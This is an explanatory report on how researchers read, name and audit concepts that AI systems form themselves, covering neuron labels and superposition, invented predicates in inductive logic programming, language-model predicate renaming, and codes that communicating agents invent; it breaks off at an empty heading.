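# Reading, Naming and Auditing the Concepts That AI Systems Form on Their Own

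## What it means to read, name and audit a concept that a system formed itself

Machine-learning systems learn to sort their inputs in ways that no programmer specified. For example, a program trained on photographs may learn to treat pictures with fur differently from pictures without it. Here, a *concept* is any such distinction that a system draws and uses, whether or not a human word matches it. The *unit* is the internal item that carries the concept, such as a symbol in a logic program, a message between two agents, or a number inside a neural network. A *label* is the human-readable name or description that somebody gives the unit after it has formed.

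People who study these concepts do three separate jobs. Reading means finding the unit and establishing what it responds to, which produces a record of its behaviour, such as a list of the inputs that switch it on. Naming means condensing that record into a label. Auditing means using labels to learn something about the system that its designers did not know, for instance that a program for sorting loan applications has a unit that tracks the applicant's postcode.

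A researcher who succeeds at one of these jobs may still fail at the next. For example, they may read a unit well but have no word for it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a network's concepts as properties of the input that humans understand. They decided against it because AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Labels can also be vague. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks, which the label alone does not settle.

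### McDermott's renaming argument

Researchers can also name a concept without reading it, and AI researchers did so long before neural networks dominated the field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) attacked this habit in hand-written programs. Programmers gave parts of their code names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which McDermott called wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

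The essay *Truly Part of You* takes a second example from the same paper, about a semantic network, which is a diagram of nodes joined by named links. One such network records that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming one node gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less impressive. Renaming everything gives G1071(G1072, G1073), which could be about happiness, hamburgers or anything else.

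Consistently renaming a program's symbols leaves every step of its computation unchanged, because what the program does depends only on how the symbols connect and what its procedures do with them. Any evidence that the program understands something must therefore still hold after the renaming. If a reader becomes less confident when the English names are removed, the lost confidence came from the reader's own knowledge of English.

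This shows that a name is no evidence of an ability. It leaves open whether G0034 has the ability, and McDermott's wording allows the researcher to prove that it does by other means. A renamed symbol may also still have meaning. Rapaport (2002), in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, quotes a 1991 claim by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum about Cyc, an enormous hand-built store of everyday knowledge. They said that if someone renamed all its predicates G001, G002 and so on, people could still work out what each name must have been. Rapaport also cites an older example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used a railway map to show that one can describe each object in a domain purely by its relations to the others.

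*Truly Part of You* argues the opposite, that deleted names "don't grow back". The two positions are compatible if the size of the structure matters, because three linked symbols fit countless subjects but a million linked statements fit very few. However, Lenat and Feigenbaum were describing something one could do, and the quoted passage doesn't report anyone trying it. Their reconstruction also depends on people "using our knowledge of the world", so a success would show that the structure narrows down the names, but not that the program knows what they mean.

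McDermott was describing programs whose parts were given suggestive names by programmers. When a system learns its own concepts, they start with meaningless names. A logic-learning program calls its invented predicate inv1, and a neuron has only an index number. A wishful mnemonic can only enter later, when a person labels the concept. The network computes the same outputs whether that person writes "dogs" or "snow".

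### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic steps. Its settings, called weights, come from training on examples. A neuron is a small unit of the network that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at one point while it processes an input, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

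A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In the usual design, the transformer, each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to the numbers in it.

A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space with *n* dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Elhage and colleagues assume that networks mostly represent concepts as directions. If two concepts have the directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen".

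A single neuron is then a special case, the direction along one coordinate axis. Where a layer applies a function such as the ReLU to each coordinate separately, there is some reason to expect concepts to line up with the axes. The residual stream has no such special axes. An engineer could change its coordinates with a linear transformation and build the reverse transformation into the weights that follow, without changing the model's outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean more than any other direction, so researchers look for directions there.

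### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Even where the axes are special, neurons often don't match concepts. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues write that in large language models a neuron rarely seems to match one clean concept. They explain this with the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, so when one concept is active, others look slightly active too. This interference causes less trouble when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two rare concepts seldom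 occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a tiny network to pass five made-up properties of differing importance through two numbers. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, as arrows at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

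If one of the pentagon's five equal arrows lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinates of the five are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Someone who reads only that coordinate would see it rise for three different properties, strongly for one and weakly for two. A ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the two readings of 0.31, which are the interference.

Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far this carries over to large networks. Superposition is also not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that the random weights at the start of training can produce such neurons even when there are more neurons than concepts. Where superposition does occur, rare concepts are the most likely to share space, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.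 This is a problem for auditing because an auditor is often looking for something the system does rarely.

One response is to change the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an attempt that used a different activation function, which gave more neurons a single meaning but made the rest harder to interpret. Another response is to leave the network unchanged and train a second one, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary.

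### Four tests of a label

A label for any kind of unit is a claim, and it can be checked in four ways. The names used below for these checks are this report's shorthand, not standard terms.

In the *prediction test*, a tester checks whether the label predicts when the unit is active. The tester collects inputs that the label covers and inputs that it does not, runs them all through the system, and counts how often the unit is active on each set. Huang and colleagues call this the observational mode.

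The *intervention test* checks whether changing the unit changes the system's behaviour in the way the label implies. Huang and colleagues do this by replacing the unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a language model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, and one of its neurons is labelled "years". The tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and inserts it when running the 2023 sentence again. If the model uses the neuron to carry the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron may well hold information about years, but the model is not relying on it for this task.

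In the *reconstruction test*, someone who has only the label tries to rebuild the internal state, and the tester measures how close the result comes. For one neuron, this is not much more than prediction. The test is much harder for a whole activation vector, which contains thousands of numbers, and a vague description will fail. A good score can still be misleading, because a writer and a reader who trained together could hide information in the wording that an outsider would not find.

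The *use test* compares people or automated auditors who have the label with others who do not, on a task such as finding a fault in the system. It comes closest to what auditing needs, but it is the least direct check of whether the label is true, because a partly false label may still point an auditor to the right place and a true one may not help.

### A label that passes one test and fails another

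A hypothetical image network answers questions about photographs. One of its neurons is labeled "dogs" because the pictures that activate it most all show dogs. A tester runs 1,000 photographs through the network.

| Photographs | Number | Neuron fires on |
|---|---|---|
| With a dog | 100 | 90 |
| Snow, no dog | 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 870 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues define precision as the share of label-covered inputs on which the neuron fires, which is 90/100 = 0.90. Recall is the share of firing inputs that the label covers, which is 90/(90 + 30) = 0.75. The harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, is 0.82, so the label would pass if the threshold were 0.8.

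Checking a label requires both precision and recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a made-up neuron that fires only on pets. The label "animal" is too broad, but only its precision of 0.5 shows this, because its recall is a perfect 1. "Dog" is too narrow, with perfect precision but a recall of 0.67.

The score also depends on which photographs the tester chose. If the tester replaces 270 of the 870 ordinary pictures with snowy ones, and the neuron fires on those too, precision stays at 0.90, but recall drops to 90/390 = 0.23 and F1 falls to 0.37, although the neuron hasn't changed. Huang and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong, but a random sample of text will so rarely contain "2001" that the error is unlikely to show. The tester therefore has to look specifically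 for cases where the label could be wrong.

The tester then intervenes on the neuron, taking 200 dog photographs and replacing the neuron's activation in each with its activation from a picture with neither dog nor snow. If the network relied on this neuron to recognise dogs, its answer to "Is there a dog?" should switch from yes to no. The answer switches in 6 of the 200 cases, compared with 5 when the tester does the same with a randomly chosen neuron, so the label fails the test.

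Superposition would explain this. Suppose the network's direction for dogs spans about forty neurons, including this one, while its direction for snow lies almost entirely along this neuron. The neuron then fires on most dogs, but the others are enough to produce the answer without it. When the tester repeats the swap on 200 snowy photographs and asks "Is there snow?", the answer changes in 150.

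Similar problems occur in real networks. Huang and colleagues tested machine-written labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and on most tasks the labels were no better than chance at picking out neurons that affected the model's answers. They add that failure on one task is not decisive, because the neuron may matter for a task that nobody tried, though each further failure weakens the case for the label.

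The obvious way to fix the invented label is to change it to "dogs or snow". The new label covers 130 of the original photographs, and the neuron fires on 120 of those and no others, so precision rises to 0.92 and recall to 1. The label now predicts almost perfectly when the neuron fires. But if an engineer trusted it and deleted the neuron to stop the network from recognising dogs, the network would still recognise dogs and would have trouble with snow.

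## Predicates and program parts invented by logic-learning systems

Concepts in logic programs are the easiest to read because the program defines each one exactly. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples instead of adjusting the weights of a neural network. Some ILP systems invent predicates for these rules and give them placeholder names such as inv1. A person reading the program can see exactly when inv1 applies, but has to choose a meaningful name for it.

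A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. For example, mother is the predicate in mother(ann, ben), which states that Ann is Ben's mother. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe an ILP task as three sets of such statements: background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. The system searches for rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible.

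Suppose the background knowledge lists everyone's mother and father, and the system has to learn the relation "grandparent". Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cal's father, so grandparent(ann, cal) is a positive example and grandparent(ann, ben) is a negative one. A system that can only use the predicates it starts with needs four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. A system that can invent predicates needs only three:

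```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Z), inv1(Z,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between two conditions means "and". Under the first rule, X is a grandparent of Y if X has the relation inv1 to some person Z and Z has the same relation to Y. Under the other two rules, X has the relation inv1 to Y if X is Y's mother or father. Most readers will recognise inv1 as "parent".

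A reader can also prove that "parent" is the right name for inv1 by comparing it with the two rules, and the result holds for every family. Someone who labels a neuron has to test it on examples, which may not be representative. The proof depends on mother and father having their usual meanings. If someone renames them q1 and q2, as in McDermott's argument, the rules only show that inv1 holds whenever q1 or q2 does.

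Some invented predicates have no ordinary name. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, give a program that removes the first four items from a list by twice applying an invented predicate that removes two. The predicate's definition is clear, but the best available label is a description such as "drop two".

### How systems invent predicates

The early systems relied on a person to name the concepts they invented. *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* (Muggleton, 1987) introduced Duce, a system that suggested new concepts to a human user called the oracle. Its main success was reorganising a program that decided whether White had won certain chess endgames, in which a king and a pawn about to be promoted face a king and a rook. The chess expert Ivan Bratko found the new concepts meaningful. This is encouraging, but it is one expert's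 opinion and does not show whether the concepts helped anyone.

*Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) presented CIGOL, a system that took examples of one predicate, produced related sub-concepts and asked its user to name each one. It also checked its generalisations by asking the user questions. Because naming happened during learning, the user could still notice when a proposed concept made no sense.

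Later systems invent predicates without this help. *Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Dyadic Datalog*, by Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, describes the method behind one such system, Metagol, which fills in templates called metarules. One metarule has the form "P(X,Y) if Q(X,Z) and R(Z,Y)", where P, Q and R are blanks for predicates. To explain why Ann is Cal's grandparent, Metagol can put grandparent in place of P and a new symbol in place of both Q and R. It can then define the new symbol using mother and father, with a simpler metarule, "P(X,Y) if Q(X,Y)". Metagol allows a few more new symbols each time it widens the search.

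The weakness of this method is that the user has to supply the metarules. Without suitable ones, Metagol cannot find a solution, whether or not the solution involves an invention. Cropper and Morel designed POPPI to avoid this. It extends an earlier system called Popper, which repeats three steps:

1. Popper generates a candidate program.
2. It tests the program on the examples.
3. If the program fails, it rules out other programs that must fail for the same reason.

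If a candidate program wrongly makes Ann a grandparent of Ben, every more general program will make the same mistake, so Popper discards them all. If a candidate misses a positive example, Popper discards every more specific program. POPPI adds invented symbols to the candidates and infers the number and types of their arguments. It tries smaller programs first, so it finds a solution with the fewest possible literals, which are the individual statements in the rules.

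This preference for short programs makes an invention worthwhile. The four-rule definition of grandparent contains 12 literals, and the version with inv1 contains 7. For great-grandparent, the counts are 32 and 8. However, the search does not favour concepts that people already have a word for, so a predicate that saves many literals may still be strange to a human reader.

### What anonymous names do to readers

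In 1988, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, proposed three criteria for machine learning that judge it partly by what people can do with the result. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it sees more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion adds a use test, in which the system must teach what it has learned to people, who should then perform better than if they had only studied the data.

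*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines measures of how well people understand a program and its predicates. A program's comprehensibility is the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The paper calls a predicate symbol public for a group if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. For example, *mother* is public for nearly everyone, while *inv1* is private. Predicate recognition is the proportion of people who give the correct public name to a predicate shown under a private one.

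Their first experiment used a family tree and four programs, for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program had the meaningless name p, and Muggleton and colleagues varied three things:

- The rules used either mother and father or the private names q1 and q2. With the private names, the people in the tree also had two-letter codes instead of names.
- The rules either did or did not contain an extra predicate, p1, which meant "parent".
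- Participants had to name the program either before or after answering seven questions about it.

Five of the questions asked whether p held between two given people, and two asked who stood in the relation p to a given person. The participants were cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the language the rules were written in. The analysis covers 78 of the 87 who started. The test was slightly easier than the definition of comprehensibility requires, because students saw the program again alongside the first question or the request for a name.

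Students given public names had higher average scores on all four programs. For grandfather, the estimated advantage was 1.55 questions out of seven (p = 0.03), and its size depended on whether the program included p1. For great-grandparent, it was 1.12 questions, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.069). This is fairly weak evidence, although it helps that all four averages favor public names. Even if names made no difference, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

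There was a much clearer link between scores and the names that students came up with:

| Program | Correct name: students, score | Wrong name: students, score | No name: students, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28, 6.68 | 46, 5.15 | 4, 4.75 |
| Grandparent | 50, 6.56 | 23, 5.04 | 5, 3.40 |
| Great-grandparent | 54, 6.76 | 18, 5.78 | 6, 3.00 |
| Ancestor | 32, 5.75 | 39, 3.08 | 7, 2.86 |

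For every program, the difference between students who gave correct names and those who gave wrong ones was significant at p < 0.001. Wrong names were often close. Students called grandparent "grandfather" or "grandson", which are too narrow, and ancestor "related", which is too broad. One description, "X and Y are connected via an internode", captures the structure of grandparent without mentioning families.

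On the grandparent questions, someone who guessed every answer and never chose "don't know" would score 3 on average. Students who misnamed the first three programs scored much higher, so they could apply a definition without having the right word for it. Students who misnamed ancestor scored about as well as a guesser.

Finding a name for a program does not necessarily help people understand it. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, some students wrote names next to the predicates before answering questions about the program, although nobody had asked them to. But in the main experiment, students who had to think of a name first did not generally score better, which surprised Muggleton and colleagues. The simplest explanation is that people who understand a program can both name it and answer questions about it. Being told to name something also doesn't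 help someone who then picks the wrong name.

The results for p1 were also mixed. It shortened the great-grandparent program the most, from eight rules to three. But students who had p1 scored better on that program only when the names were private and the naming question came last, and the effect was marginal (p = 0.09). A shorter program isn't necessarily easier to follow, since the reader has to learn the new predicate before using it.

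Students who found the right name for a predicate usually did so faster than those who settled on a wrong one, except when the predicate was ancestor. Muggleton and colleagues therefore suggest that if someone takes a long time to name an invented predicate, the system could show them some pairs for which it holds.

### A rule that students could apply but not find

The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as a made-up chemistry problem. Participants saw a list of substances and what two reactions, q1 and q2, turned them into, along with some pairs that were "exothermic" and some that were not. A pair was exothermic if two reactions in a row, each either q1 or q2, led from the first substance to the second. Metagol learned this as four rules, one for each combination of q1 and q2.

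The participants were 43 students with a good background in Prolog and logic. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from the examples and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test. The other 21 did an unrelated task instead, then saw the rules and took only the second test.

Thirteen students in the first group tried to write a rule, and one succeeded. A typical error was writing only the rule for q2 followed by q1, which misses three of the four combinations. Without the successful student, the group's average score rose from 1.76 to 5.24 out of seven after they saw Metagol's rules (p < 0.001). The other group, which had not taken the earlier test, scored 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. Practice therefore cannot be the main reason for the high scores.

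Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and the evidence for this problem is good. The initial score of 1.76 is below what guessing would give, so part of the improvement may come from students who first answered "don't know". But 5.24 is still a large gain over guessing.

A written definition in terms of q1 and q2 helped the students. Metagol's four rules contained no invented predicate, so the experiment doesn't show that people benefit from invented predicates. The students also didn't need an informative name. Most applied the rule well even though the word "exothermic" had nothing to do with how it worked, since real reactions release heat for reasons other than their place in a sequence of two.

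### Names from language models

When a program contains dozens of invented predicates, asking a person to name them all is slow and may require an expert. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tried to automate the job. Their method has three steps:

1. Each of several language models receives the rules and suggests a name for every unnamed predicate. It does this three times, since its answers vary.
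2. Each model picks the best of its own suggestions.
3. Some of the models also act as judges and score the competing names. A correct and precise name gets 1, a correct but overly general one gets 0.5, and a wrong one gets 0. The name with the highest total wins.

Seven models suggested names, and four of them (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Command R+) also served as judges, so a judge could be scoring its own suggestions. As a check, 14 people scored most of the names on the same scale.

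For most of the tests, Gentili and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and hid the original names. One test instead used a program that the ILP system Popper had learned about which places someone can reach on a road map. It contained an invented predicate that meant "connected by a road or a one-way street". The table shows how many names each model got right.

| Rules | Names to find | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini | Command R+ | Llama 3.2 | Falcon3 | FalconMamba |
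|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Family relations | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grandparent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cousins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 16 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Least common multiple | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road map | 1 | 1 (GPT-5) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini each found 25 of 26 names, not counting the road map, for which GPT-5 replaced both models. Some of this success may come from memory, because family relations and basic arithmetic are standard textbook examples. The road map is a counterexample, because Gentili and colleagues made it up for this study and four of the six models still gave it a suitable name.

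All these models are old by late 2026, and several were small even for their time, so the failures of Llama, Falcon3 and FalconMamba are weak evidence of what current models can do. When the models had to find one name at a time, FalconMamba also improved from 0 to 11 of the 16 arithmetic names, whereas Falcon3 and Llama did slightly worse.

The judges' mistakes matter more for auditing. In the rule for the least common multiple, two hidden predicates stood for multiplication and division. The model judges preferred `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` to `multiply` and `computeLcmFromGcd` to `divide`. Both preferred names describe where the predicate appears in this program, but not what it computes. The human judges chose `computeProduct` for the first predicate, and `divide` tied with `divideValues` for the second. These predicates appeared only as conditions within the rule, so the judges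 had no definitions to read and had to infer the meanings from context.

In another case, the model judges gave higher scores to isDivisible for a predicate that Gentili and colleagues had originally called isDivisor. This reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but 12 is divisible by 3. A reader who trusted that label would get the order of the arguments wrong. Gentili and colleagues also marked "divides" as incorrect, even though "3 divides 12" means the same as "3 is a divisor of 12".

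Some human judges were generous too. Four of the 14 gave full marks to "ancestor" as a name for the predicate that meant "parent", and another four gave it half marks, although "ancestor" is too broad because it also covers grandparents. The judges still scored "parent" highest. In general, people and models agreed except on the harder predicates.

The method did much worse on real chemistry. Gentili and colleagues took a set of rules from a standard mutagenesis dataset, used to predict whether a compound causes genetic mutations. They hid 24 names for chemical structures and asked GPT-4o and o3-mini to suggest new ones. Many of the suggestions were plausible descriptions, but Gentili and colleagues could not tell whether they were good and concluded that an expert in the field should decide.

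A reader needs to know the molecules or study the rules very carefully to notice when a name is poor. Anthracene and phenanthrene, for example, are both made of three fused benzene rings, arranged in a straight line in anthracene and at an angle in phenanthrene. GPT-4o called the first "fused aromatic tricycles non overlapping" and the second "fused aromatic tricycles adjacent", but the edges where the rings join don't overlap in either molecule, so "non overlapping" does not distinguish them. The names from o3-mini, which ended in "no bridge" and "with bridge", come closer, because phenanthrene has a bond linking the two shared edges and anthracene does not. Gentili and colleagues point out that the test was unusually hard because they had hidden nearly all the names at once.

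A language model may also change the program when it should only rename its parts. Llama once rewrote most of the family rules. In an early trial, Command R+ added a helper predicate to a chemistry rule, which Gentili and colleagues took as a sign that language models might be able to invent predicates directly. An auditor can avoid unwanted changes by copying only the names from the model's answer into the original rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) still lists getting machines to form concepts that their designers did not specify as an unresolved challenge.

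Names can also affect a system's performance if a language model is part of it. LILO, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues presented in 2023, builds a library of reusable functions from programs that solve a set of tasks. A compression algorithm turns recurring pieces of code into functions without meaningful names. In a step called AutoDoc, a language model then writes a name and a short description for each function, based on examples of its use. Grand and colleagues found that this documentation made the library easier for people to read and helped LILO solve new tasks, because the language model that writes its programs could use the functions better. Renaming inv1 to "parent" has no such effect on a logic program. In a system like LILO, a wrong name could mislead the system as well as the person auditing it.

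### When a definition is readable but hard to grasp

Only 32 of the 78 students correctly named the ancestor program, even though it has just four rules with p1 included. One of the rules is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is the parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. Some students may have been tired, since this was always the last problem, but beginners in programming are also known to find recursion difficult.

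Long definitions cause a different problem. One of the chemistry rules has 16 conditions, which together pick out six atoms joined in a ring. GPT-4o named it "aromatic hexagonal bond pattern". The word "aromatic" is wrong, because aromatic rings have a special type of bond, and the rule records each bond's type but accepts any type. Anyone who knows Prolog can see this from the rule's text, but must check all 16 conditions to be sure.

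Nesting makes this much worse. If a program has ten invented predicates, each of which uses the one below it twice, it has only ten short rules, but writing out the top predicate in the original vocabulary takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps. A reader can avoid this by naming the lower predicates and using those names to read the higher ones, but then one wrong name near the bottom makes the reader misread everything above it. The experiments so far involved far smaller programs. Cropper and Morel allowed at most three rules in theirs, and the longest program the students read had eight.

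## Codes that communicating agents invent

An invented predicate comes with rules that define it. Neural networks that learn to communicate with each other also use symbols whose meanings nobody chose, but those symbols have no written definitions, so an observer can record every message without knowing what any of them means.

Researchers often study such codes in referential games, which go back to the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A simple version works like this:

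1. The speaker sees two pictures and knows which one is the target.
2. It sends the listener one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, such as the number 37.
3. The listener sees the same pictures in random order and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both agents receive a reward.

At first the symbols mean nothing. Training reinforces choices that earned a reward, and after thousands of rounds the agents settle on a code. The reward depends only on the final pick, so any code that distinguishes the two pictures works equally well.

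### Translating messages by what a listener would believe

Some agents exchange lists of numbers instead of single symbols. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, called these messages "neuralese" and built a dictionary between them and English. Translation programs usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, but neuralese has none. Andreas and colleagues instead treated two messages as translations of each other if they would leave a listener with similar beliefs about the speaker's situation.

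Let z be a message, x_a what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. The listener's belief β gives the probability of each possible x_a after the message arrives:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

Bayes' rule gives this belief from how often speakers send z in each situation. For people, Andreas and colleagues estimated those frequencies from human descriptions and game transcripts. The mismatch between a message z and a possible translation z′ is then:

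q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

E is an average over situations in which speakers would use the messages. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of β · ln(β/β′) over the speaker's possible situations, where β and β′ are the probabilities of a situation under the two messages. It is zero if the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The translation of each neuralese message is the English phrase with the lowest q.

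For example, suppose a driver in thick fog is equally likely to be before, in or past a crossing. The table gives invented figures for how often speakers send each of three messages in each place, followed by the belief each message should produce.

| Message | Before | In | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralese message | 10%, belief 0.1 | 80%, belief 0.8 | 10%, belief 0.1 |
| "crossing now" | 4%, belief 0.2 | 12%, belief 0.6 | 4%, belief 0.2 |
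| "ok" | 60%, belief 0.33 | 60%, belief 0.33 | 60%, belief 0.33 |

For "crossing now", the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.09. For "ok" it is 0.46, so "crossing now" is the better translation. A translator that chose the phrase people most often say in the same situations would pick "ok", even though the listener learns nothing from it.

Andreas and colleagues also considered matching messages by what they make the listener do, but rejected this because it can require a false translation. Suppose the listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small" and knows only two words, "few" and "many", for shapes with few or many sides. The target is a large hexagon, but only "few" reliably makes this listener pull the right lever. A translator that matches messages by their effect on the listener would therefore say "few", although a hexagon counts as "many".

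Matching beliefs still gives some guarantee about actions. If q is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. For "crossing now", the loss could be as high as 0.43, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a q of 0.005 or less.

The tests in *Translating Neuralese* used colours, photographs of birds and a driving game. A listener received a message and had to choose which of two situations the speaker was in, so random guessing would score 0.50. The last three columns show how well an English listener did with translated neuralese.

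| Game | Agents using their own code | People's English | Belief matching | Likeliest phrase | Random phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The English listener was a model of human judgements, and it agreed with real people 77% to 83% of the time. For colours and birds, the translations worked about as well as people's own descriptions. In the driving game, the translations lost most of the information.

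The dictionary also has to return something for every message. For birds, its only options were the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions. If the agents used a distinction that none of these phrases covers, the dictionary would still return the nearest one. The value of q would show this, but a user who saw only the English phrase would not know the fit was poor.

### Codes that don't work like words

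A dictionary is most useful if each symbol keeps its meaning when it appears in a new combination. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested when this happens, using 64 made-up objects that each had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. An answerer agent saw an object, and a questioner agent had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, after asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each.

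The agents trained on 80% of the objects and solved all of those perfectly. Their accuracy on the rest depended on how much freedom they had:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object something like a serial number. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. With 12 answer symbols, the agents could have used one for each colour, shape and style, but instead the meaning of the second answer depended on the first.

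Only the most restricted agents developed a code that a person could easily learn. They used X, Y and Z to ask for colour, shape and style, and the answer "1" meant blue after X but triangle after Y. Twelve such entries describe all the answers. Kottur and colleagues removed the memory and cut the vocabulary at the same time, so these results don't show which change mattered more. The test set had only about 13 objects.

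Even a symbol that seems to match a familiar concept may work differently. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier referential game with photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as beavers and bayonets. They measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the speaker's internal representations, in the listener's, and in the input both received from a network trained to recognise objects. They scored how well these three sets of similarities agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

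After successful training, the speaker and listener agreed almost perfectly with each other, at 0.98, but each agreed with the input at only 0.33. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the speaker, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the experimenters switched the target to the other input in the same pair, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. This suggests that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this low-level property".

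In a harder version, the speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so each might see a different beaver. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The best agents scored 83% on new photographs, so they must have communicated something that different beavers have in common. But they also scored 87% on noise, so "beaver" is an unlikely translation for any of their symbols.

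*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can win such games with hash codes, which are short codes computed from an image's raw values regardless of what it shows. A person who sees several animals in the photographs that go with symbol 37 may label the symbol "animal". The label might even pass a prediction test on those photographs, but the noise experiment shows why it could still be wrong.

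### Newer translators

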